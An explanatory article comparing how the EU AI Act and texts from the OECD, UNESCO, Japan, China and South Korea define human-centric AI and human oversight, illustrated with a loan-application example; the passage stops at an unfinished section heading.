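# How regulations and standards define human-centric AI and where human oversight belongs

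## What do human-centric AI and human oversight mean?

Human-centric AI is artificial intelligence that its makers or regulators say puts people first. The phrase appears in laws, declarations by international bodies and technical standards, usually as praise and seldom with a definition. Readers have to work out from the surrounding text which people come first (customers, workers, citizens, humanity at large) and in what respect (their safety, their legal rights, how easily they can use the software, how well their lives go). Human oversight, a narrower idea, means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can intervene to reduce the risks it creates.

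Policymakers usually link human-centric AI to human oversight. The reasoning is that a machine remains a tool if a person stays in charge of it, and tools serve people. Recital 27 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises ethics guidelines written by experts whom the European Commission appointed. In it, "human agency and oversight" means that AI works as "a tool that serves people" and respects their dignity and autonomy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same link more carefully. It calls on those who build and run AI to respect "human-centred values", among other things, and, "to this end", to put in place safeguards such as a capacity for human oversight. Legal scholars also link oversight to other values. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), for example, treats oversight as a means to fairness.

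The phrase "to this end" describes the relation correctly, because human-centric AI is an aim and human oversight is a safeguard, and a system can have either without the other. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that a car's automatic emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Hardly anyone would conclude that the brake fails to put people first. Conversely, a lender might use a model to pick out the customers most likely to accept a high interest rate. Its staff could oversee the model very well, watching it all day and stopping it whenever it malfunctions, and the borrowers would still pay too much.

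A person can also be part of a process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux describe someone who must click "approve" on every case for the process to run, but who exercises no judgment. They attribute part of the confusion between involvement and oversight to vocabulary. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. Others use "human on the loop" to mean roughly that the process runs without the person but the person can step in.

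### What force the different texts have

The effect of the word "human-centric" depends on where it appears. The longest and most detailed text on the subject is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes in it.

The articles of an EU law set out its rules. The recitals are numbered paragraphs before the articles that give the legislators' reasons. The *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU institutions' manual for drafting laws, tells drafters to write recitals in non-mandatory language and to keep rules out of them.

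The European Court of Justice held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a preamble has no binding legal force, and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A German company had collected a subsidy for exporting cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990. Customs officials later wanted the money back because the cheese was for processing and was not the commercial Gouda the company had declared. A recital in the preamble stated that the subsidy rates were for cheese that people eat directly, and the German court asked whether this ruled out the payment. Under the European court's ruling, the company could keep the subsidy if the cheese fitted one of the product codes in the regulation.

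Judges use recitals to work out the purpose of an unclear article, so a recital about human-centric AI might affect the outcome of a close case, but it can't create a duty that no article contains.

Article 1 of the AI Act includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in the law's purpose, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The article is binding law, but it states a purpose and gives companies no instruction to follow.

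Other articles of the Act do contain instructions, but the most important ones do not apply yet. These cover high-risk systems, which are AI systems in certain listed uses or in certain regulated products. Companies were to comply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for the products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

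International recommendations have no legal force. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, can adopt decisions that bind its members, but it chose a recommendation for AI. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment that the governments signing up are expected to do their best to fulfil.

Such texts can still shape the law. The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023. EU legislators wanted the AI Act's definition to stay close to international work, and most of it now matches the OECD's word for word, including the list of things a system may produce ("predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions"). Companies may therefore have to obey a statute that uses the OECD's wording even if their government never signed a binding promise about AI.

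Technical standards are documents in which experts, mostly working through national and international standards organisations, agree on how to do something, such as size a screw thread or carry out a risk assessment. Following a standard is voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known AI standard published in 2023, helps organisations set up a system for managing their AI. Following it does not prove compliance with EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

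A harmonised standard is the exception, a voluntary document with a legal effect. It gets that effect in stages:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that covers particular requirements of a law.
2. Their experts draft and adopt it. For AI the work falls to a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law.
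4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last stage, authorities must presume that a company which follows the standard complies with the law, unless they can prove otherwise. Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that before that stage the document has no special legal status, however good it is. Under the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not create a presumption that the company meets any other requirement.

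The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, which include human oversight but not being human-centric. This is a first sign that the law treats the aim of human-centric AI differently from the safeguard of human oversight. Engineers can write a specification for a stop button far more easily than for putting people first.

The drafting has run late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two organisations agreed to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, hoping to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they adopted the one on quality management on 12 July 2026. Adoption is only the second stage in the list above. The European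 Parliament and Council also gave the missing standards as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

### Provider, deployer, user and affected person

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, a software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the program is a deployer. A chain that built the program for its own use, under its own name, would be both.

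The legal definition of a deployer excludes private use, so a job applicant who asks a chatbot at home to improve a cover letter is not a deployer.

The division matters for oversight because the two parties control different things. *Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on sale. The deployer has the staff and decides how much time and authority they get.

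"User" is a looser term that Article 3 does not define. It sometimes means the deployer as an organisation, but more often, as here, it means the individual at the screen, such as the personnel officer who reads the program's ranking.

An affected person is someone about whom a decision is made, in this case the applicant. Affected persons often never see the system and may not know it exists. The legislators noted in recital 13 that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer, and they mentioned "affected persons" in the definition of AI literacy. A negotiating text from the European Parliament, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined the term, but the final Article 3 does not. Article 3 does include a collective term, "operator", for everyone on the supplying and using side: providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives.

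The OECD instead defines "AI actors" as those who play an active part in building or running a system, and "stakeholders" as everyone involved in it or affected by it, directly or indirectly. People affected by a system therefore count as stakeholders, but so does the company that built it.

A designer who promises to put people first may be thinking only of the user and overlook the people the system affects. A clear, pleasant screen helps the personnel officer, but it doesn't ensure that the applicant gets fair consideration.

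### A loan application in five steps

Loans are a good running example because several systems and people usually affect the result, and because the law covers them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. The figures below are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to the same lender.

1. A credit agency computes a score for each of the 10,000.
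2. The lender's software rejects the 3,000 applicants whose scores fall below a cut-off.
3. A model recommends yes or no for each of the other 7,000.
4. An employee of the lender signs each of those 7,000 decisions.
5. Applicants whom the lender has rejected may appeal.

All 10,000 applicants are affected persons. The lender is the deployer of the model in step 3, and the employee who sees its recommendations is the user. The model's provider could be an outside software firm or the lender itself. The credit agency is a separate business that has its own scoring system and serves many other lenders.

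For whom did its makers design this process, and where in it should a person stand?

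## How does European law define human-centric AI?

The AI Act uses the term "human-centric" in Article 1 but never defines it, although Article 3 of the 2024 text defines 68 other terms. Lawmakers took the phrase from earlier EU papers, which are the best guide to what they meant by it.

### The experts' definition

In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that it called human-centric because it put people at the centre of the technology's development. It then appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from companies, universities and civil society, to write ethics guidelines. The group's first draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

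The experts used the term in several senses, which are collected in Krištofík's *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early in the guidelines, human-centric AI means AI that serves humanity and "the common good", with the aim of increasing people's welfare and freedom. Later, it means that human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. In a passage about design, it means leaving people a meaningful opportunity to choose.

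The glossary at the end of the guidelines contains the closest thing to a formal definition. It describes a human-centric approach as one that "strives to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI. The approach relies on respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU treaties and in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. The experts based all of these rights on human dignity. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings that are "part of the human ecosystem", and the flourishing of future generations.

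The glossary entry is about rights, while the earlier passage is about welfare, and a lender can satisfy one and fail the other. One lender might use a model to pick out the customers most likely to accept a high interest rate. If it discriminates against nobody, guards its data and explains its decisions, it may well respect everyone's fundamental rights and still leave its borrowers poorer. Another lender might bring cheap credit to thousands of poor families with a model that turns down everyone from one ethnic group. It would fail the rights test even if total welfare went up.

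A definition based on rights is easier to check, because judges have decided many cases about discrimination and privacy but have no comparable body of law on the common good. It also covers everyone, since everyone has dignity. A loan applicant who never sees the lender's software counts as much as the employee who uses it.

### The Commission's shorter version

On the same day, the European Commission published its own paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls AI a tool for serving people and names greater human well-being as its final goal. The Commission wanted AI to enhance people's abilities and not replace them, and it asked for access for people with disabilities. This passage omits the experts' language about moral status. The Commission moved the environment, "other sentient beings" and future generations to the sixth of seven requirements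 for trustworthy AI.

Under "human agency and oversight" in the paper, the Commission wrote that "the overall wellbeing of the user" should be central to how a system works. Read literally, that covers the lender's employee but not the applicant. The Commission probably didn't mean to exclude the applicant, since a few lines later it asks for attention to the safety "of all concerned".

In the paper, the European Commission also expected ethical AI to give European companies a competitive advantage by establishing "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". The term was therefore partly a marketing label from the start, which may be one reason nobody hurried to define it precisely.

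The European Parliament linked human-centric AI to human control. In October 2020 it asked the Commission to propose a law whose first principle would be "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" AI, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation. Human control is much more specific than serving the common good, and it is also different, because people can keep complete control of a system that harms others.

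In 2022 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca et al., 2022), which gathers 230 terms from standards, policy papers and legal texts. For human-centric AI, it reprints the experts' glossary entry and credits it. Krištofík's view that this made the entry the working definition across the EU's documents seems too strong, because the compilers collected existing definitions and wrote their own only where they found none, and the publication carries a notice that its contents need not reflect the Commission's position. The publication also uses the name inconsistently, with "human-centric" in the title and "human-centred" in the recommended citation.

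### What reached the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft of Article 1 listed the kinds of rules in the law but stated no purpose. Parliament wanted the law to state one, and in June 2023 it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament and Council's file on the law gives the aim as promoting "human centric and trustworthy" AI and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and other interests.

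The version that Parliament approved in March 2024, after negotiating with national governments, adds a new first purpose. Article 1, as the European Parliament and Council enacted it, begins with improving "the functioning of the internal market", the EU's single market for goods and services. Human-centric AI comes second, followed by protection against harmful effects and support for innovation. The article lists environmental protection with democracy and the rule of law, but the list omits other living beings and future generations.

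The negotiators kept Parliament's sentence calling for AI to be a "human-centric technology", although some commentators write that they dropped it. The sentence comes from draft Recital 4a, one of the June 2023 amendments that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the Official Journal. It is now the second sentence of Recital 6, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* reproduces: "As a prerequisite, AI should be a human-centric technology."

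The negotiators cut the text that followed. In Parliament's draft, AI should not replace human autonomy or assume the loss of individual freedom, and it should primarily serve the needs of society and the common good. Parliament also asked for safeguards to ensure that developers built ethics in. The final recital replaces all this with a single sentence, under which AI should be "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". This is almost word for word the Commission's line from 2019. The negotiators thus replaced the experts' aim of the common good, which Parliament had revived, with the Commission's aim of well-being. The recital does not define well-being or explain how to measure it.

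Parliament also lost a more important provision, its draft Article 4a, which would have told everyone who builds or uses AI systems to make their best efforts to follow a set of general principles. Parliament described these as a framework for a human-centric European approach. It specified that applying them would create no new obligations, but the draft would have put them among the articles. They ended up in Recital 27, where the lawmakers call them non-binding, credit the experts' guidelines with helping to design human-centric AI, and encourage companies and standards bodies to take the principles into account. Recital 27 also includes personal autonomy, which had disappeared from Recital 6, as part of human agency and oversight.

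Mantelero's *The AI Act* (2025) takes Parliament's draft into account, including Article 4a, but still finds that the core of the law is risk management, not principles made for AI. Mantelero explains this historically. Lawmakers tend to tolerate a new technology's early side effects in return for the benefits they expect later. In the early Industrial Revolution, steam engines often exploded, but strict liability for the damage came only after safety measures had become cheap. On this account, the mixed aims in Article 1 are a compromise, and "human-centric" is the part that burdened industry least.

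Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The first recital of the amending law, in the version from the Council of the EU (2026), repeats the phrase "human-centric and trustworthy AI" to describe the Act's purpose but does not define it.

### Does the term bind anyone?

The EU AI Act does not make human-centric AI a direct obligation, since the purpose clause in Article 1 contains no instruction that a company could break. *Human-Centric Ethics* (Biber, 2025), a speech to a Benelux parliamentary meeting, calls human-centric ethics a foundational principle of the Act. That is a fair description of where the law came from, but it doesn't follow that anyone can sue over the principle.

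The term could still influence a court case. EU judges interpret an unclear provision by looking at its wording, its context and the purpose of the law that contains it, and Article 1 states that purpose. If a lender turns someone down on a model's recommendation, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the model played. If the lender sends accurate statistical weights that the applicant cannot follow, a judge may have to decide whether "meaningful" means meaningful to the applicant or to a statistician. The judge could cite Article 1 and Recital 6, reason that a law for promoting AI that serves people should give them explanations they can use, and decide for the applicant.

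The argument works because Article 86 already contains a right, and the purpose only helps determine its scope. If the same applicant had received the loan and complained that the interest rate was bad for their well-being, there would be no article of the Act to interpret. A judge could not derive a right from Recital 6 instead, because the European Court of Justice ruled in the cheese subsidy case that preambles have no binding force.

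The lender's lawyers can also cite Article 1, because its purposes include promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation. They might argue that writing a plain-language account of every model would hinder both. Because the clause has so many aims, a judge could use it to support either result. The term "human-centric" would probably change the outcome only in a case that was already close.

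The Act offers the experts' ideas one other route, through voluntary codes of conduct. Under Article 95, EU and national authorities are to encourage these codes, which may include elements of the EU's ethical guidelines. A company that signed up and then ignored its code might have to answer to its customers or to a consumer authority for misleading customers, so the term can gain some force through the company's own promise.

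### Why the internal market comes first

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect human rights or improve people's lives. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can cross borders. Lawmakers may pursue other aims in such a law, and are supposed to seek a high level of protection for health, safety and consumers, but the law must actually help the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the power to improve the internal market is not a general power to regulate it.

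Promoting human-centric AI therefore could not be the Act's only purpose, whatever Parliament preferred. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) also finds that the Act is firmly committed to fundamental rights but, because of its legal basis and purpose, cannot by itself guarantee that people will be able to enforce some of them. It is a sensitive subject among member states how far the EU should protect such rights and how far national constitutions should.

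The legal basis also limits what national parliaments can do. Recital 1 of the regulation (European Union, 2024) refers to the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders, and rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A country that found the EU's idea of human-centric AI too weak could not simply impose a stricter one on the same products. One exception, in Article 2, lets countries keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers whose employers use AI.

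Italy has tested how much room this leaves with Law 132 of September 2025, which promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", meaning with people at the centre. Under its own terms, the law must be interpreted in line with the AI Act and adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act. Its practical content is in its rules for particular occupations. Doctors keep the final decision about a patient's treatment. Judges keep every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. Public officials remain solely responsible for the measures they adopt, whatever software they used. These rules give "anthropocentric" a fairly definite meaning: an identifiable person decides. This is closer to Parliament's "human-controlled" than to the experts' emphasis on rights and dignity, and it doesn't guarantee patients a better decision than the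 AI would have made.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Article 7 does not use the word "human-centric", but it requires each country that joins to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. Unlike Recital 6, Article 7 creates an obligation under international law. That obligation falls on governments, which can choose the measures, so a rejected loan applicant could not rely on it against the lender unless national law allowed that.

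Krištofík suggests that the convention could help with interpreting the EU's vaguer phrases, despite the lack of a direct institutional link. The link may be stronger than this suggests, because the EU signed the convention in September 2024 and its judges try to read EU laws consistently with treaties that the EU has ratified. If the EU ratifies the convention, they would have a legal basis for considering dignity and autonomy when they interpret the AI Act.

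### Is the label empty?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who helped write the 2019 guidelines, called their central concept, the human-centric approach, both "anachronistic" and "trivially true", according to Krištofík. The second criticism is easy to understand, because no government would promote AI that serves nobody, and a description that fits every possible policy gives companies no guidance.

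*The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, a DataEthics.eu report by Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch for an EU-funded project, lends the charge some unintended support. Aguerre and Hasselbalch set out to supply the definition they found missing, and they list separate meanings in law, ethics, "direction" and history. The legal meaning they give is the EU's own AI regulation, with its method of weighing benefits against risks. If that is what the term means, the AI Act's purpose of promoting human-centric AI is circular, because it amounts to promoting AI that complies with the Act.

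The charge that the "human-centric" label is trivial goes a little too far. Under "direction", DataEthics.eu puts human welfare and flourishing ahead of an AI system's economic success, which many companies would find demanding if they were held to it. The label also treats AI as a tool for people, which rules out two ideas that people in Brussels took seriously. In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. Floridi, in Krištofík's account, recalls having to keep "fanciful" talk of AI with subjective experience out of the experts' text, and was content that the Act treats AI as a technology for solving problems. However, the label gives a lender no guidance on how to treat its applicants.

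Krištofík extends the charge of anachronism, arguing that the problem goes deeper than poor drafting. On this view, the EU's texts assume a particular kind of human being, an independent, rational, property-owning individual, and set that person against the machine. Krištofík examines this assumption using critical posthumanism (a separate movement from the one for enhancing human bodies), which is concerned with whom the law means by "the human" and whom it leaves out. The experts' glossary, for example, mentions animals and nature as parts of the *human* ecosystem, so they seem to matter only for what they do for people. Human oversight also reflects the assumption, because it presupposes a person who stands outside the system and can control it.

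As a remedy, Krištofík proposes that the law stop ranking humans above everything else at the outset and treat people, machines and the environment as parts of one network. The proposal follows Floridi's information ethics, in which everything that exists as information has some inherent value. Krištofík insists that human values would be safer under this approach, and cites as evidence a study of AI in the courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella. It found that accountability improved when courts built AI fully into their work and stopped treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning.

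Some of this is convincing. Who counts as "the human" matters in practice, as the Commission's sentence about the well-being of the user shows. Krištofík borrows an example from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people discussing "meaningful human control" focus on the operator and overlook the people living under the drones. Loan applicants are overlooked in the same way, though they face less danger.

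The claim that the human-machine division defeats the Act's own aims is harder to accept. If the environment gets weak protection, the simplest explanation is that lawmakers wrote few binding duties about it. They could add a limit on energy use and still keep the term "human-centric". Krištofík also overstates how much control the texts demand, describing the Act as requiring "absolute oversight". The Act's main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, and the experts, in a passage that Estévez Almenzar and colleagues reprint, thought that human intervention in every decision cycle was often "neither possible nor desirable". The court study shows that a rigid split between judge and software can work badly, but this finding is compatible with putting people first, because accountability in a courtroom still means people answering to other people.

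Other scholars think the term already has enough content, because it is shorthand for human rights. Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia (2024), in *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework*, distinguish its product-design sense from its policy sense, in which ethical and human-rights principles guide AI so that it improves welfare and freedom while respecting fundamental rights. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* argues for rights because they work as both a moral and a legal language. They belong equally to every person, impose duties on others, and can be enforced in court. A company can't satisfy them by publishing a list of principles, a practice that critics call ethics washing.

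This is the most workable reading, and it fits the experts' glossary entry. However, the sentence in Article 1 that promotes human-centric AI also requires a high level of protection for fundamental rights, so "human-centric" adds nothing there if it only means respecting those rights. If it means something more, no EU law defines what that is.

Recital 6 raises a further difficulty because rights and well-being can conflict. The same article on human rights says that rights protect basic goods that are part of people's well-being, but it also stresses how much they differ from utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one with the greatest total benefit. The aim of "increasing human well-being", taken alone, might allow one person to be sacrificed for a larger gain to others, which rights forbid.

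Mantelero accepts that human-centric AI depends on protecting rights but doubts that the Act provides adequate means to protect them. Its main instrument is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must carry out before they first use a high-risk system. A lender must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do about it. Mantelero wants clearer criteria and a template that companies can follow, and wants affected people to take part. He objects to leaving the method to standards bodies because they lack the right expertise in fundamental rights. Even a much better assessment would cover only risks to rights. It could show that a model rejects too many women, but the lender would need another measure to find out whether borrowers were better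 off for having their loans.

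## How do other governments and international bodies define it?

Governments outside the EU also use the phrase, and they define it no better than the EU does. When reading their texts, it helps to ask who the "human" is (each individual, the people as a whole, or the nation), what the drafters want to protect or promote, and what anyone must do as a result.

### The OECD and UNESCO

In 2019 the OECD gave one of its five AI principles the heading "Human-centred values and fairness". The paragraph under it dealt with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, so "human-centred" was in effect a name for those three things. In May 2024 ministers took the term out of the heading and put "human-centred values" into the paragraph, next to human rights. Read literally, the new text treats human-centred values as an addition to the other three, although the examples (such as dignity, privacy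 and labour rights) hardly changed and the OECD explains the new headings only as a clarification. The revision is slightly clearer about who the human is, because "autonomy" became "autonomy of individuals".

The ministers also changed the safeguard from a "capacity for human determination" in the 2019 text to a capacity for "human agency and oversight" in the current one. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, while "oversight" only requires someone to monitor the system and be able to step in. If a lender's software approves loans automatically while a manager watches the error rate, there is oversight, but no person decides who gets a loan. In both versions, safeguards should suit the context, so even the 2019 text did not require a human decision in every case.

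Another edit changes what people should be able to challenge about an AI system, from its "outcome" in 2019 to its "output" now. The drafters were probably just tidying up the vocabulary, but for a rejected borrower the outcome is the refused loan, while the output may be only a score.

UNESCO (2021), the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It is the most individualistic of the texts compared here, since it bases human dignity on the "intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being". It also says AI should improve people's quality of life. It is more direct than the other texts about who defines quality of life, leaving this to individuals or groups as long as their definition violates nobody's rights or dignity.

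UNESCO says "final human determination" should apply where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. Elsewhere, people may choose to "cede control in limited contexts", but responsibility must stay with a person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO's definition of human oversight also includes "inclusive public oversight", which could mean oversight by an elected council or through a public audit, as well as by an employee monitoring the system.

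All this is voluntary. According to *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a commentary from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, many states insisted on this during the negotiations.

### Japan's principles and Japan's law

Japan adopted the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, ten days before the EU's experts published their final guidelines. The *Social Principles* rest on the values of dignity, diversity and sustainability. Under dignity, they warn against a society that depends too much on AI, or that uses it to control people's behaviour through the "excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience". Diversity means that people with different backgrounds and values can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers new businesses, smaller social disparities and the climate.

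The human-centric principle, which like the others is not binding, forbids uses of AI that infringe constitutional and international human rights. It also states that people must "judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI. This protects the people who use a system much more than the people affected by it.

In May 2025 Japan passed an AI law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025). The term "human-centric" does not appear in the official English translation. The law aims for better lives for citizens and a sound economy, and its basic principles add industrial competitiveness and national security. It mentions citizens' rights as something that misuse of AI might harm. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes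 Japan as relying instead on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure.

The phrase reappeared in December 2025, in a guideline that the Act required the government to write. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), issued by Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body that the prime minister chairs, puts "human-centricity" first among ten elements to consider. This element includes the principle that a human should make the final decision on the "scope and conditions" for using AI. A person therefore decides where and on what terms an organisation uses AI but need not decide each case, so a lender could satisfy this with one board vote.

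### China's "people-centred" formula

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens its list of proposals with a "people-centered approach". The goal is the well-being of humanity, on the condition that society is kept secure ("on the premise of ensuring social security") and humanity's rights and interests are respected. These rights are described as belonging to humanity rather than to each person, although later paragraphs call for personal privacy and oppose discrimination.

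In the ministry's proposals, the "equal rights" to develop and use AI belong to countries, whatever their size or social system. The second proposal is respect for national sovereignty. The ministry also wants AI to always remain "under human control", but it doesn't specify which humans should have control or at what stage.

The Initiative remains China's position. China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025. China's newer documents put more weight on growth and access. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good", and its *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) calls for integrating AI deeply into the economy and society.

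All of these are proposals to other governments. China's binding rules are more specific. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which protects a political order. Its 2021 law on personal information protects individuals by letting them demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests, and refuse such a decision if it was made by automated means alone.

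### South Korea's binding duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, two days after the government promulgated an amended version, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers. The original Act's purpose clause, in a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), combines "human rights and dignity" and quality of life with national competitiveness. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act's limits in social security, Yang (2025) sees a mixture of a rights-based European model and an industry-based American one, with slightly more weight on industry.

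Unlike the other texts in this comparison, South Korea's AI Basic Act attaches detailed duties to particular uses. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including loan assessments and government decisions about who qualifies for public services. According to the law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the operator of such a system must give a "meaningful explanation" of its results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. The operator must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

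The Act's duties fall on operators, which Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes as businesses that provide high-impact AI or build it into their products and services. In *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, Kim (2026) interviewed Jang Yeo-kyung, a digital-rights advocate, who calls this the Act's biggest flaw because it exempts hospitals and companies that simply use AI themselves. Jang wants the law to treat affected persons, such as the patient or the job applicant, as holders of rights. The Act does this in part by defining affected persons, which the final EU law does not, and by providing that they should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

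South Korea uses the label "human-centred" in its voluntary texts. The science ministry used it in ethics guidelines in 2020, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. In August 2026, the government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of ethics principles, grouped its concerns by who could be harmed. This grouping specifies which humans are meant more clearly than most legal definitions do. Individuals may rely on AI too much and lose autonomy. Society faces disinformation, changing jobs and the question of paying people whose work trains AI. For humanity, the concerns are natural resources and future generations.

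### What the English versions hide

The Chinese phrase behind "people-centered" is *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), roughly "taking people as the root", where *ren* means a person or human beings in general. Official translators also use "people-centred" for Chinese leaders' political slogan *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, in which *renmin* means "the people" as a political body. An English reader who takes the word in the Initiative as a reference to that slogan is therefore reading too much into it. The collective emphasis comes from the rest of the sentence. That emphasis is stronger in the ministry's Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, which has "common well-being" where the official English has only "wellbeing".

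The translation "social security" is more misleading. The Chinese term, *shehui anquan*, means the safety of society, but readers may take the English to mean pensions and benefits and conclude that China made welfare a condition of AI development.

Taiwan's basic law on AI, *人工智慧基本法* (Presidential Office, 2026), also contains *yi ren wei ben*, but gives it a quite different political meaning by tying it to human autonomy, the rule of law and democratic values.

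Translations of South Korea's law differ on whose dignity it protects. CSET has "human rights and dignity", while Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese law journal, has the rights and dignity of citizens. The journal is closer, because the Korean word is *gungmin*, the people of the nation. Japan's Act uses the same word, pronounced *kokumin*, for the citizens whose lives AI should improve. The Japanese title of the *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), as the OECD's database gives it, instead uses *ningen*, human being. Courts in both countries extend many constitutional rights of "the people" to foreign residents, so the word alone would not exclude foreigners, but it does give some basis for arguing that they are excluded.

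Even the Korean duty of oversight has different English translations. Cooley uses "human intervention and supervision", while Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* uses "human management and supervision", which is the literal translation. "Intervention" suggests a power to change individual results, which the Korean words do not clearly include.

| Text | Who is the "human"? | What does it protect or promote? | What duty follows? |
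|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 revision | Individuals, but also "people and the planet" | Rights, democratic values, inclusive growth | Governments promise their best efforts |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Each individual, and communities | Dignity, rights, quality of life as people define it | None in law |
| Japan, 2019 principles | Human beings of diverse backgrounds | Dignity, diversity, sustainability | None in law |
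| Japan, 2025 Act | The people of the nation | Daily life, growth, competitiveness, security | Businesses cooperate with the government, without penalties |
| China, 2023 Initiative | Humanity, and states | Common well-being, a safe society, sovereignty | None in law |
| South Korea, Act in force since 2026 | The people of the nation, and affected persons | Rights, dignity, quality of life, competitiveness | Operators of high-impact AI must explain, supervise and document |

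### A city allots its flats

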